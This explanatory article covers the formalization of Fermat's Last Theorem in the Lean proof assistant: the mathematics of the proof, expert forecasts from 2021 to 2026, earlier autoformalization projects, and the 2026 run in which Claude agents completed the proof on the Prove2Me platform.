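# Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem as a Milestone in Forecasts of AI Mathematics

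## What is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and why was it used to measure AI?

Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT) is the statement that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. For n = 2 there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637, adding that he had a marvelous proof which the margin was too narrow to hold. Nobody found that proof, and most mathematicians now believe it was wrong. The British mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. A referee's questions exposed a gap, which Wiles closed a year later with his former student Richard Taylor, and the corrected proof came out in 1995.

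A formal proof is an argument written in a programming language, with every step spelled out down to the axioms of mathematics, so that a computer can check it. Fermat's Last Theorem has had a complete formal proof since August 2026, when Anthropic's AI model Claude finished one in 11 days. For years before that, forecasters had used such a proof as a test of when AI could translate research mathematics into a form that computers can check.

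The forecasters wanted to know when a machine could carry out the enormous task of translating the existing proof into a form a computer can check. The truth of the theorem was not in question. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, leads the human effort to formalize FLT. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he put his own confidence in the existing proof at 99.9% and that of most number theorists at 100%.

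### Proof assistants, Lean and Mathlib

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in its own language. The user states a theorem and then supplies the steps, and the program accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic from the axioms or from something already proved. Lean, a free and open-source system that first appeared in 2013, is now the most widely used, according to Math Scholar's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. FLT looks like this in Lean, in a form adapted from the Imperial project's code as a commenter on Hacker News reproduced it:

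```
theorem fermat (x y z : ℕ+) (n : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces three positive integers, a natural number n, and the assumption (labelled `hn`) that n is greater than 2. The second line states the conclusion. The proof belongs after `by`, but here there is only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean gives a warning for any theorem whose own proof contains `sorry`. Formalizing FLT means replacing `sorry` with a proof that contains no `sorry`, either directly or in any result it relies on.

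Lean on its own contains very little mathematics. Most of what its users rely on is in Mathlib, a community library of definitions and proved theorems in which human reviewers examine each addition. *On the ingredients for Fermat* (Buzzard, 2024) described it as covering most of an undergraduate degree and some material at master's or early doctoral level. By April 2026, after 8.5 years of work, it had 2.25 million lines of code. Later authors can use a Mathlib theorem in one line, but they have to build anything the library lacks from what it already contains.

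Formalization means rewriting a human proof so that a proof assistant can check it, and autoformalization means having a machine do the rewriting. As recently as 2023, autoformalization looked out of reach. *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026) attributes this to a lack of training data. AI models had learned to write Python from billions of lines of examples, but only millions of lines of Lean existed, and no large collection paired ordinary mathematical sentences with their Lean translations. By March 2026 companies were autoformalizing hundreds of pages at a time, though there was still no such collection.

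### The proof in outline

The proof is by contradiction. Karatarakis (2024) summarizes it in *A formalization of Deligne's theorem*: a solution of Fermat's equation gives an elliptic curve, the curve gives a Galois representation, the representation gives a modular form, and that modular form cannot exist.

Every n above 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime, and a solution for n gives a solution for any divisor of n (a⁶ is the cube of a², for instance). So the theorem only needs to be proved for n = 4 and for odd primes. Fermat himself proved the case n = 4 and Euler proved n = 3, which leaves the primes p ≥ 5.

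**The Frey curve.** Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive integers a, b and c. Then the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) defines an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve whose points can be added by a geometric rule. Yves Hellegouarch first linked such curves to Fermat's equation in the late 1960s, and in the 1980s Gerhard Frey pointed out how odd this one would be. Its discriminant, a number whose prime factors are the primes at which the curve degenerates, is (abc)²ᵖ divided by 2⁸. Every prime factor other than 2 therefore has an exponent divisible by p, which is far too regular for an ordinary curve.

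**Ribet's theorem.** A modular form is a highly symmetric function on the upper half of the complex plane that can be written as a power series. An elliptic curve is *modular* if the coefficients of some modular form match the number of solutions to the curve's equation modulo each prime, with finitely many exceptions. Each form has a level, a whole number that describes which symmetries it has. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that if the Frey curve were modular, the pth powers in its discriminant would make it possible to replace its form with one of level 2 that agrees with it modulo p. No form of the required kind exists at level 2, so the Frey curve cannot be modular.

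The modularity theorem states that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers comes from a modular form. In the 1980s it was still a conjecture, which many number theorists thought inaccessible. Wiles and Taylor proved it for semistable curves, which degenerate only in the mildest way. The Frey curve is one of these. Their argument begins at the prime 3, where a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell supplies a modular form that matches the curve modulo 3. A "modularity lifting" theorem then turns this partial match into a full one. For curves where the information at 3 is too weak, Wiles switched to the prime 5. The Frey curve must therefore be modular, which contradicts Ribet's theorem, so a, b and c cannot exist.

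**Mazur's theorem.** Ribet's theorem applies only if the Galois representation in Karatarakis's chain is irreducible. This representation describes how the symmetries of the algebraic numbers move the points of the Frey curve that give zero when multiplied by p. Those points form a two-dimensional space over the integers modulo p, and the representation is irreducible if no line in that space is mapped to itself by all the symmetries. Irreducibility follows from Barry Mazur's 1977 theorem, which lists every possible combination of rational points of finite order (torsion points) on an elliptic curve over the rationals. The Frey curve has three rational points of order 2, at x = 0, x = aᵖ and x = −bᵖ. If a line were mapped to itself, there would also be a rational point of order p, either on the Frey curve or on a closely related curve that also has three rational points of order 2. Mazur's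 list excludes that combination for every prime p from 5 upward.

Claude's proof follows the same route, in the version that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor published in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof establishes the deep theorems only in the special cases it needs.

### Why 150 pages rest on thousands

The two papers that completed the proof in the 1990s total only 129 pages by Anthropic's count, or about 150 by Buzzard's, because they cite earlier results, such as Mazur's theorem, without proving them. A Lean proof can use only results that Lean has already checked, so a complete formal proof must include Mazur's argument, which takes another 150 pages. It must also include the results that Mazur cited, and so on down to what Mathlib already contains. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem similarly brings in a body of hard analysis. Buzzard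 estimated the total at 2,000 to 3,000 pages. Four years earlier, *Formalising Fermat* (Buzzard, 2022) had put it at "many thousands" of pages, even taking all of undergraduate mathematics for granted, so these figures are rough. Formalization lengthens the text further because it must spell out steps that a human proof leaves for experts to fill in.

Page counts also don't reflect the work of writing definitions, which worried Buzzard most. Before Lean can check a theorem about an object, someone has to define that object in Lean. In 2024 Buzzard described going to the London number theory seminar every week and hearing proofs of theorems that nobody could yet even state in Lean. In April 2026 his list of what a full proof needed and Mathlib lacked included Shimura varieties (geometric spaces used in much of the theory linking modular forms to Galois representations) and automorphic forms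 (the broader family to which modular forms belong).

Whoever writes such a definition also has to prove basic facts about the new object so that others can use it. The definition of a Riemannian manifold, a standard notion in geometry, took Mathlib's contributors many months of thought, experiment and review. A mistake in a definition can also waste a lot of work, because Lean will accept correct proofs about the wrong object.

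### Why forecasters chose it

The idea of formalizing FLT predates modern AI. In 2005, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed converting Wiles's proof into a form that computers could check, as a challenge for formal verification. Proof assistants at the time were nowhere near ready for the task.

FLT was also on a well-known list of theorems. The Dutch computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps a web page, *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, that records which theorems from a "top 100" have formal proofs and in which systems. The list dates from 1999, and a talk on the ACL2 prover, also titled *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, credits it to Paul and Jack Abad. Their criteria were a theorem's place in the literature, the quality of its proof and the unexpectedness of the result, but not the difficulty of formalizing it. Wiedijk calls the list "rather arbitrary", and most of its entries are elementary,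 starting with the irrationality of the square root of 2. People still used it to compare proof assistants, "rightly or wrongly" in the words of David A. Wheeler.

By September 2022 there were formal proofs of 98 of the hundred theorems. The two left were FLT and the isoperimetric theorem (that a string of fixed length encloses the largest area when it forms a circle), which presented no real obstacle. Buzzard suspected that FLT was on the list as "some kind of joke", and guessed that its proof involved perhaps a couple of orders of magnitude more mathematics than the other 99 put together. By May 2024 FLT was the only theorem left, and it remained so until Claude's proof brought the count to 100. Because FLT was so much larger than the rest, the list was a poor measure of steady progress, but FLT worked well as a single distant milestone. Lean's website presented it as a benchmark for verification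 technology for this reason.

The theorem also had practical advantages for anyone writing a forecast question. It was well known, and a program can check an AI's proof without a panel of judges. The statement is also short enough for a non-specialist to compare the Lean version with the English one. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Jireh Loreaux, a Lean user, expected mathematicians to accept a formal proof quickly because the statement is so easy to compare. He also thought it folly to suppose that no human checking would remain, and gave the example of a spoof file that quietly redefines the power sign so that every power equals 1. "FLT" is then trivially true, since 1 + 1 is not 1.

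Formalizing FLT was a harder test than the famous earlier formalizations because of the mathematics in its proof. Those earlier projects covered the four color theorem, the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres and the odd order theorem about finite groups, whose proofs are long but concern simple objects. The proof of FLT draws on number theory, algebra, geometry and harmonic analysis, all of which have to work together in one library. The nearest precedent was the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a 2019 theorem about intricate modern objects in 85,000 lines of Lean. Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and others finished it in July 2022. The project's success persuaded Buzzard that formalizing Wiles's proof should be possible, "or at least to start".

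The first big successes of autoformalization repeated the older pattern. In March 2026 the company Math Inc autoformalized the proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions, in about 200,000 lines. The same month a team at Meta autoformalized a 700-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics in a week, using 13,000 Claude agents at a cost of about $100,000. Buzzard pointed out that in every such case the definitions were either in Mathlib already or easy to write. To formalize FLT, by contrast, a machine would have had to build large pieces of missing theory, get the definitions right, and then use them to prove hard theorems. It would not have had to discover a new proof, because the literature already contained one.

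### The Imperial project

Most forecasts used the existing human effort as their reference point. Buzzard had been talking about teaching Lean a proof of FLT since 2017. In October 2023 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, awarded him a grant of about £1 million, which pays for full-time work from October 2024 to September 2029. The project is open source, and anyone with the necessary skills can contribute. It is organized around a "blueprint", a detailed written proof with a graph of all the intermediate statements. A volunteer picks a statement whose prerequisites are in place, translates its proof into Lean and submits the code. If Lean accepts the proof, Buzzard can merge it without worrying whether the volunteer understood the mathematics.

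Buzzard's grant was to reduce FLT to the 1980s, which means proving in Lean that a precise list of theorems known by the end of that decade implies FLT. He described this as formalizing Wiles's paper "but not the references". The assumed results include Mazur's theorem and most of the theory of Shimura varieties. In 2024 Buzzard told an audience that he was not claiming the full formalization would be done within five years. "Formalizing FLT" could therefore mean either the complete proof or this reduction, and only the reduction had a budget and a deadline. The reduction was also much smaller, with some 150 pages of argument to formalize instead of several thousand.

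The project also follows a different proof from the one outlined above. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the description published with the code, credits the route almost entirely to Richard Taylor. Buzzard had asked Taylor for a proof that used as little analysis as possible. This modern variant needs neither Ribet's theorem nor Langlands–Tunnell, but it still requires Mazur's theorem, as every known proof does.

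Two further promises to the EPSRC explain why the project did not just try to finish as fast as possible. One was to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, where other people could use them for research unrelated to Fermat. Buzzard spent most of 2025 working on a theorem about spaces of automorphic forms, known since the 1960s. His plan allowed him to assume it, but he wanted the main objects it involves in the library. The other promise was a dynamic document in which a reader could explore the modern proof and open any step to see the details behind it.

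Claude's proof goes well past the promised reduction but leaves both of these undone, because its code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept and it follows the older proof. Buzzard wrote on Xena in September 2026 that he guessed Anthropic would consider its job finished and was unlikely to produce the explorable document. He said his own work on the project would continue.

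## When did experts expect a complete formal proof, and on what grounds?

Before 2026, the few specialists who put a date on a complete formal proof named years between about 2030 and 2050. Buzzard gave dates only for the smaller job of reducing FLT to results known in the 1980s. In April 2026, four months before Claude finished the proof, he still saw no path to a complete formal proof by 2029.

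### Forecasts from 2021 to 2023

In March 2021 the logician Harvey Friedman explained on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list why he was skeptical of proof software. He argued that serious mathematics depends on major intellectual jumps, and he saw no evidence that any program could make them, though he accepted that technology might help with bookkeeping and minor jumps. As a "ridiculously extreme case", he asked whether anyone on the list thought the jump from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, to a proof of FLT would be possible by 2100.

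Josef Urban, a computer scientist who works on automated reasoning, answered the same day in *Clarification of Skepticism* (Urban, 2021). He offered to bet that FLT would be formally verified by 2050, and he estimated that a machine would prove it automatically by 2070. A formal verification checks a proof that already exists, and either people or machines can write the code. For an automatic proof in Urban's sense, the machine would start from the axioms and some basic number theory and have to discover everything else itself. Urban thought this much harder than what Wiles did, because Wiles "knew a lot already". Claude worked from published papers, so its proof fulfills the 2050 forecast but does not test the 2070 one.

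Urban called the 2050 date "quite conservative given the recent progress" and thought a complete formal proof could come much sooner if formalization became easy and widespread. People who offer a bet tend to choose a date they expect to beat, so 2050 was probably well after his best guess. In 2014 he had allowed 25 years for autoformalization, but Urban (2026) recalls in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* that experiments with neural translation in 2018 led him to expect it much sooner. For the 2070 estimate he cited the AlphaGo programs, which had gone from no knowledge of Go to superhuman play, and he conceded that this part was far more speculative.

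Buzzard based his forecasts on which parts of the proof people were already working on. He went through the modern proof in a September 2022 talk and named the people involved. Chris Birkbeck was developing the theory of modular forms in Lean. Buzzard's doctoral student Jujian Zhang was formalizing a principle that carries results from analysis over to algebraic geometry. María Inés de Frutos Fernández was starting on class field theory, a large, older part of number theory on which the rest of the argument depends. Some parts had no one working on them: Mazur's theorem was out of reach for the time being, and Buzzard admitted that he did not understand Langlands's theorems on harmonic analysis well enough to supervise a project on them.

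He concluded that a full formal proof was a long way off. He thought it likely that within five years, by 2027, FLT could be reduced to "several highly nontrivial statements about 20th century mathematical objects". He never gave a date for the complete proof, perhaps because such an estimate can only cover the parts that somebody has taken on.

Buzzard reasoned in much the same way when he wrote his grant proposal in 2023. Formalization projects up to then had covered at most a few hundred pages of ordinary mathematics, and each had needed several authors. He later recalled that formalizing 2,000 pages had seemed possible but certain to take a very long time, so he promised only the reduction.

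That June, the Lean community argued about how long it would take to formalize all of FLT. Lars Ericson, a newcomer to the forum, had publicly encouraged the Fields medalist Terence Tao to do it, suggesting that it would take him only two weeks. In *Will FLT be formalized soon?*, Ericson (2023) gave the current assessment as "around 2030 for a team" and thought that Tao might be much faster. Experienced users found two weeks absurd, and Jireh Loreaux called it "ludicrous" for any person or team at that time.

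Johan Commelin, who had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, replied that nobody could even write out a detailed proof of FLT in ordinary English in two weeks, because there would be several thousand pages to type. He claimed this would be true even if the writer could take for granted anything already formalized in any proof assistant, use any library in the world, and email experts who always replied within a minute. Even at 100 pages a day, the writer would have only 1,400 pages after two weeks. Joseph Myers argued that if some formalizers were ten times as fast as others, they might reduce 500 person-years of work to 50, or 100 to 10, but two weeks would still be "orders of magnitude too small".

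Three years later the formalization took 11 days, but Commelin and Myers were right about people. Their arguments were based on how much text had to be written and how fast a person can write it, and the answer is very different when thousands of agents can write at the same time.

### The first large autoformalizations

In July 2025 Tao and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich reported that progress had slowed on their 18-month effort to formalize the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number and puts a tight bound on the error. In September the startup Math Inc announced that its AI system, Gauss, had finished the task in three weeks (Ornes, 2026, *The Great Disruption*, Science News). The comparison slightly overstates Gauss's advantage, since many of the human participants were learning Lean while they worked on the project.

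Lean users questioned Math Inc about how much Gauss had done by itself. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, explained on the company's behalf that people had written the blueprint and checked the critical Lean statements by hand. When Gauss could not manage a step, a mathematician broke it into smaller ones. Jason Rute, another forum member, counted about 30 definitions in the project, all very basic, and expected a definition-heavy project like FLT to be "a very different beast". He did not think the approach would scale to FLT at that point, and joked that Math Inc's Jared Duker Lichtman would first have to learn the proof. Gauss was indeed limited by its need for someone who understood the argument well enough to break it into smaller steps.

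Rute also asked Buzzard whether he would be happy or sad if Math Inc scooped him on FLT. "I would be elated!" Buzzard replied. He added that he was very unsure how well these systems would handle definitions, which remained his main doubt until the following summer.

Urban used much less supervision a few months later. He gave a coding agent a topology textbook, a little-known proof checker called Megalodon and a few pages of working rules. A script sent the agent the same short instruction every time it stopped, which he estimated happened 1,000 to 2,000 times. In the two weeks to January 4, 2026, the agent wrote about 130,000 lines of formal topology. The subscription cost him about $100 for that period, though metered prices would have been far higher.

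Urban's account contains evidence for both sides of the later dispute about definitions. Early on, the agent sometimes wrote stubs or special cases where the book had a general definition, and Urban worried that it would forget this and build on them. But the agent also filled a serious gap in the book. The book's proof of the Tietze extension theorem, which extends a continuous function from part of a space to the whole space, relies on facts about infinite sums of functions that the book had not yet established. After almost four hours of fruitlessly working out the terms of the sum one at a time, the agent built the missing theory and finished a proof of more than 10,000 lines.

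Urban concluded that autoformalization might become easy and ubiquitous during 2026. In April, *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) described a complete formalization of the same material in a different proof assistant and repeated his forecast that most reasonably written textbooks and papers might be formalized within the year. Wiles's references are considerably harder than most textbooks, so the forecast did not extend to FLT, but it showed that some people in the field were considering timelines of months.

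Buzzard told Science News in 2026 that he had not yet seen an advance in AI that would help with his work. He allowed that in five years some tool might formalize FLT easily, and wondered whether autoformalization would "be able to eat the literature". He also doubted whether he would finish the reduction itself in the planned five years, because a theorem his team had completed in January had taken so much effort.

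Two larger results followed in March. One was sphere packing, which also built on human work. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a human project that began in March 2024 and whose final stages Gauss completed in February 2026. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case, which Buzzard had heard took a week. EPFL, where one of the original provers works, reports in *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) that finishing dimension 8 took five days and that dimension 24, at more than 200,000 lines, took two weeks. Math Inc's *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) presents the pair as the only formalization of a Fields Medal-winning result from this century.

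The other was the combinatorics textbook, which came much closer to running without mathematicians. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, divided the work among some 30,000 agents with different roles. Sketcher agents translated a chapter's definitions and theorems into Lean, leaving the proofs blank. Prover agents filled in the proofs. Reviewer agents then checked the code and, separately, whether each statement matched the one in the book. In a week, the system formalized all 340 target definitions and theorems in 130,000 lines of code, at a cost of around $200 a page.

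The team said it picked this book because Mathlib already had the machinery the book needed but very little of its content, and because the book gave complete proofs with few references to other works. Wiles's papers need machinery that Mathlib lacked, and their proofs rely on many other works.

### Buzzard's talk of April 2026

Buzzard made the fullest case yet against a quick proof in a talk in Exeter on April 8, 2026. He was "still confident" of completing the reduction by 2029 and expected to have a clear blueprint for it by the end of 2026. He could not yet see how the whole theorem might be finished by 2029, though he noted that AI optimists expected it within a year.

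He jokingly made the optimists' case himself. A full proof of FLT is about 2,000 to 3,000 pages long, and Meta had just taken a week to formalize what he said were 700 pages. So he could take the grant money, go on a cruise around the world, and come back in 2028 to formalize all of FLT in a week with whatever tools were then available. He would have delivered far more than he had promised, and everyone would be happy.

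At 700 pages a week, 2,000 to 3,000 pages would take about three to four weeks, even without any improvement in the tools. But the book was shorter than Buzzard thought. Gloeckle and colleagues put it at a little over 500 pages, and at that rate the work would take four to six weeks. At their price of $200 a page, it would cost $400,000 to $600,000.

Buzzard rejected the calculation because it treats all pages as alike. In his view, companies doing autoformalization needed to show that their software worked, so they chose targets that looked impressive and were within reach, as human formalizers had done for decades. Among the recent successes he cited, the prime number theorem has a statement a schoolchild could follow. The sphere packing result needs the Leech lattice, an arrangement of points in 24 dimensions, but its definition only has to list 24 explicit vectors and take all their whole-number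 combinations. The definitions in the combinatorics textbook took a line or two of Lean each. He said it did not follow from these successes that anyone could autoformalize an arbitrary 700-page textbook.

The full proof of FLT needs much more complicated objects. Buzzard's list included Shimura varieties, automorphic forms, L² cohomology and the construction that turns an algebraic variety over the complex numbers into a geometric space on which one can do analysis. Mathlib had none of these, and adding them would take very careful planning. Buzzard did not plan to add them himself. Nearly all their uses in the proof are in theorems from before 1990, which his project could assume, so writing the definitions would have been "a huge distraction".

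He had also asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms in Lean. These generalize modular forms to several variables, and his own version of the proof needs them. The AI's first definition was wrong, its second, after he complained, was less wrong, and its third was nearly right. By then he thought it would have been easier to write the definition himself.

This single trial, with one system and a leading expert as the critic, supports more than one conclusion. Buzzard took it as a sign that AI could not yet formalize such definitions. But the attempts improved each time he objected, which suggests that much of what the system lacked was a critic. The day before, the mathematician Bin Dong had asked Buzzard how to get an AI to fill that role, and Buzzard thought it was an interesting question. Meta's reviewer agents were already doing something similar, but only for easy definitions.

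Buzzard ended his argument with two challenges for anyone who believed that autoformalization would completely solve FLT:

- **Mazur's theorem.** Mathlib already had everything necessary to state the theorem. The proof needs versions of certain curves, the modular curves, that make sense over the whole numbers. Buzzard called these a "baby special case" of what the general theory of Shimura varieties requires.
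- **Moduli spaces of PEL abelian varieties.** Abelian varieties are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves, and PEL refers to three kinds of extra structure they can carry (polarizations, endomorphisms and level structures). A moduli space is a geometric space in which each point stands for one such object. The task was to define these spaces over a number field, together with the universal family of objects that they describe.

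Buzzard said that every known proof of FLT needs both Mazur's theorem and a definition of a moduli space. These were useful tests for a forecaster because each was a specific step that had to come before the full theorem or along with it. Success is easier to check for Mazur's theorem, since Lean can confirm a proof, while only a person who knows the subject can judge whether a definition is the right one. Claude proved the case of Mazur's theorem that FLT needs on the fifth day of its run.

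Buzzard showed the audience a tweet from an employee of Math Inc, one group of optimists. He said that he had never stopped laughing despite the tweet, but reserved the right to stop later. He also mentioned "Math Inc's plan to formalize all of FLT", which would require the missing definitions, unlike his own plan.

People at Math Inc usually described a larger ambition, with FLT as a small part of it. Auguste Poiroux told Scientific American that they wanted to turn the content of any paper or book into Lean automatically and check it at once. *This year's NASEM meeting* (2026), a post on the mathematician Michael Harris's blog Silicon Reckoner, quotes a June New York Times article in which Jesse Han responded to mathematicians who had criticized the company's conduct. Han said that their reaction had "hardened my resolve" to use AI to "formalize all of mathematics". Neither remark included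 a date. Christian Szegedy, also at the company, gave Science News a date for a different goal, predicting that AI would solve problems beyond human mathematicians during 2026.

### How the page count compared with the outcome

Claude finished in August, eight months before the optimists' "within a year" ran out and 24 years before the deadline in Urban's bet. The run took 11 days. The estimate based on page count was three to six weeks, two to four times the actual time, which is very close for a forecast of this sort.

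Nearly all of the calculation's inputs were nonetheless wrong. The combinatorics textbook took about 260 lines of Lean per page. At that rate, FLT would have needed between 520,000 and 780,000 lines. Claude's proof has about 13 million, by Anthropic's count, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. The proof was therefore between 13 and 25 times as long as the page count implied. Claude's agents made up for the extra length by writing far faster than any earlier system.

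| Formalization | Date (2026) | Lines | Time | Lines per week | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology textbook (Megalodon) | January | 130,000 | 2 weeks | 65,000 | Urban |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (Lean) | March | 200,000 | 2 weeks | 100,000 | EPFL |
| Combinatorics textbook (Lean) | March | 130,000 | 1 week | 130,000 | Gloeckle and colleagues |
| Topology textbook (Isabelle) | April | 85,000 | 24 days | 25,000 | *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* |
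| Fermat's Last Theorem (Lean) | August | 13 million | 11 days | 8.3 million | Anthropic |

Claude's agents wrote about 64 times as many lines a week as Meta's. Lines of code are a crude measure, especially across different proof assistants, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. At Meta's pace, 13 million lines would have taken 100 weeks. The estimate of three or four weeks came out close by luck, because it badly understated both the size of the job and the speed of the machines, and the two errors largely canceled.

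A page of this proof took many times more code than a page of combinatorics, which also gives Buzzard some support. One would expect this difference if someone had to build the definitions and their basic theory first, though some of it may only reflect wordy machine-written code.

Even at the slowest rate in the table, the work would take well under a year once a system could do it at all. The Isabelle team, which was the slowest, covered 241 pages in 24 active days, or about ten pages a day. At that rate, FLT would take 200 to 300 days. All the rates therefore implied a much shorter job than the person-years people had in mind in 2023, and more agents could shorten it further.

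Nobody could predict from a page count when a system would first be able to formalize the proof. The calculation assumes that the system can handle every page, and in April Buzzard disputed that assumption on the basis of a failed trial. He may well have been right about the tools he had seen, but they improved within weeks.

The clearest sign came in June, from work on a different problem. An OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, using a theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Buzzard describes two formalizations of the argument in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog. In late May, the company Logical Intelligence autoformalized the argument with the number theory theorem as an assumption. Buzzard's plan for FLT similarly assumes the theorems of the 1980s. A month later, Boris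 Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had steered the company's new model Sol to a complete formalization, with no theorems assumed. Sol had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks, about three times Meta's pace.

That code included proofs of hard theorems in global class field theory. Buzzard had helped to run a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025, when the global part had "seemed like a fantasy". He ran Sol's code on his own machine and confirmed that it proved nontrivial theorems about number fields. He wrote that this was perhaps when "the penny really dropped" and he realized that large AI-generated developments of mathematics were inevitable. His April view had changed in less than three months, and by July he was using an AI company's tool on background theory for his own proof of FLT.

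Experts predicted too late a date partly because Buzzard had in mind a stricter standard than proving FLT requires. He wanted definitions that Mathlib's reviewers would accept and that other mathematicians could build on for years. A proof of one theorem needs only definitions that are correct and usable enough to complete it, and Claude's code did not have to pass Mathlib's review. Forecasters who based their estimates on Mathlib's slow growth were therefore estimating how long a harder task would take.

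In April, Buzzard said that he could not see a path, but also that AI would get better at definitions, though he did not know when. It would be unfair to read this as a confident prediction of failure. Anyone who inferred a low probability for 2029 from it was adding a judgment about the pace of AI that he had declined to make. The estimate based on page count wrongly left out the obstacle altogether, but it did better because the obstacle was overcome so quickly.

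Even after the events of June, he did not expect a complete proof that summer. He was at a music festival with poor reception when a stranger emailed him about an "End-to-end Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem". According to TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he dismissed the sender as a crank.

Claude's agents also overestimated how long the work would take. On the fourth day of the run, one of them noted that the project's estimate for Ribet's theorem was months. Anthropic reports that on the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening, and within another week they had proved the part of Ribet's theorem they needed.

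## How did Claude complete the proof in August 2026?

Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in parallel on Prove2Me, a platform that tracked what they had proved and what remained. They started in the early hours of Friday, August 7, 2026. At 10 pm US Eastern time on Monday, August 17, they finished the last step, and the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem proved. Anthropic rechecked the whole proof and announced it on September 4.

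Anthropic reports that the agents proved 30,300 theorems and that the final proof uses about 29,500 of them. The agents wrote some 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files, about 18 per theorem. Buzzard puts the code at more than 13.4 million lines. The agents generated about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or roughly 200,000 per theorem. They ran on a general-purpose model that Anthropic uses internally for research and rates as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

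### The failed attempts

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for AI formalization, had the idea of testing whether Claude could make progress on FLT. Several early attempts failed. The agents had some success at first, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026). DAPLab is the Columbia lab where Peng and Shuze Chen built Prove2Me with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha.

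Code from the failed attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate. That is more than 700,000 lines, over five times the length of Meta's combinatorics textbook in Lean. The agents could evidently already write usable Lean, but they could not keep it organized.

The team then moved the work to Prove2Me and used a new harness (the software that runs the agents and gives them tools) based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 11 days and six billion tokens cover only this last run. Anthropic has not said how long the earlier attempts took or whether they used the same model, so the effect of the platform is hard to separate from any improvement in the model. DAPLab credits the platform, but DAPLab members helped build it.

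### How Prove2Me divides the work

Many large Lean projects keep their theorems in a shared set of files, with `sorry` wherever a proof is missing, and contributors fill in the gaps. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) gives two reasons why this breaks down with many agents. When someone changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Agents that edit the same files also make conflicting changes, so someone has to review and merge their work in a single queue, which became the bottleneck in Meta's project.

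Prove2Me gives every theorem its own card, which holds the statement in Lean, ending in `sorry`, and a description in ordinary mathematical language. To prove a statement, an agent submits a separate file that contains exactly the same statement with a proof, and the platform compiles it. An agent can also disprove a statement by submitting a proof of its negation. Nobody can edit a statement after publication, so any correction has to go on a new card.

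A proof on the platform may also rely on theorems that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Its main theorem is that any set of more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube includes a corner joined by edges to at least √n others in the set. Huang derived this from three lemmas about matrices. On Prove2Me, an agent can write the derivation first and import the three lemmas as unproved statements. Each lemma is then a separate problem, and an agent can work on one without downloading or compiling the main theorem. Once all three lemmas have proofs, the platform automatically marks the main theorem as proved.

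Repeating this step many times produced a directed acyclic graph with FLT at the top and thousands of simpler statements below it. Each theorem links to the ones it relies on, and the links never form a loop. An agent could pick any unproved statement at the bottom and either prove it or split it further. The graph also served as a shared memory, so an agent that had lost track of the work could look up which statements had been proved and which still needed proofs.

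Because statements and proofs were in different files, a new proof of one theorem never forced Lean to recompile another. Agents could use the descriptions to search the growing collection in ordinary language, and Prove2Me's instructions are to look for an existing theorem before writing a new one. Reuse could save a lot of work. On August 16, one agent had been treating a statement about the coefficients of modular functions as a fairly large job until a reviewing agent suggested a shortcut. The statement followed in a few lines from two lemmas already on the platform and a construction finished that afternoon.

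This way of working also made the proof much longer. In a self-assessment that Anthropic published with its timeline of the run, Claude reported that roughly two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files because each card's proof had to stand alone. Generated preambles make up 31% of the code by bytes. They switch off some of Lean's automatic behavior so that each proof compiles under fixed conditions. The count of 13 million lines therefore overstates how much mathematics the agents formalized.

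On Prove2Me, a person normally has to confirm that a project's goal, definitions and main intermediate lemmas are stated correctly before the project opens. For FLT, people supplied only the goal, and the agents wrote the other statements and checked one another's. The risk was limited because nobody can prove a false intermediate statement, and if a statement is too weak, the proof of the theorem that depends on it will not compile. A bad definition could waste days of work, but it could not make Lean accept a false version of FLT as long as the goal was right.

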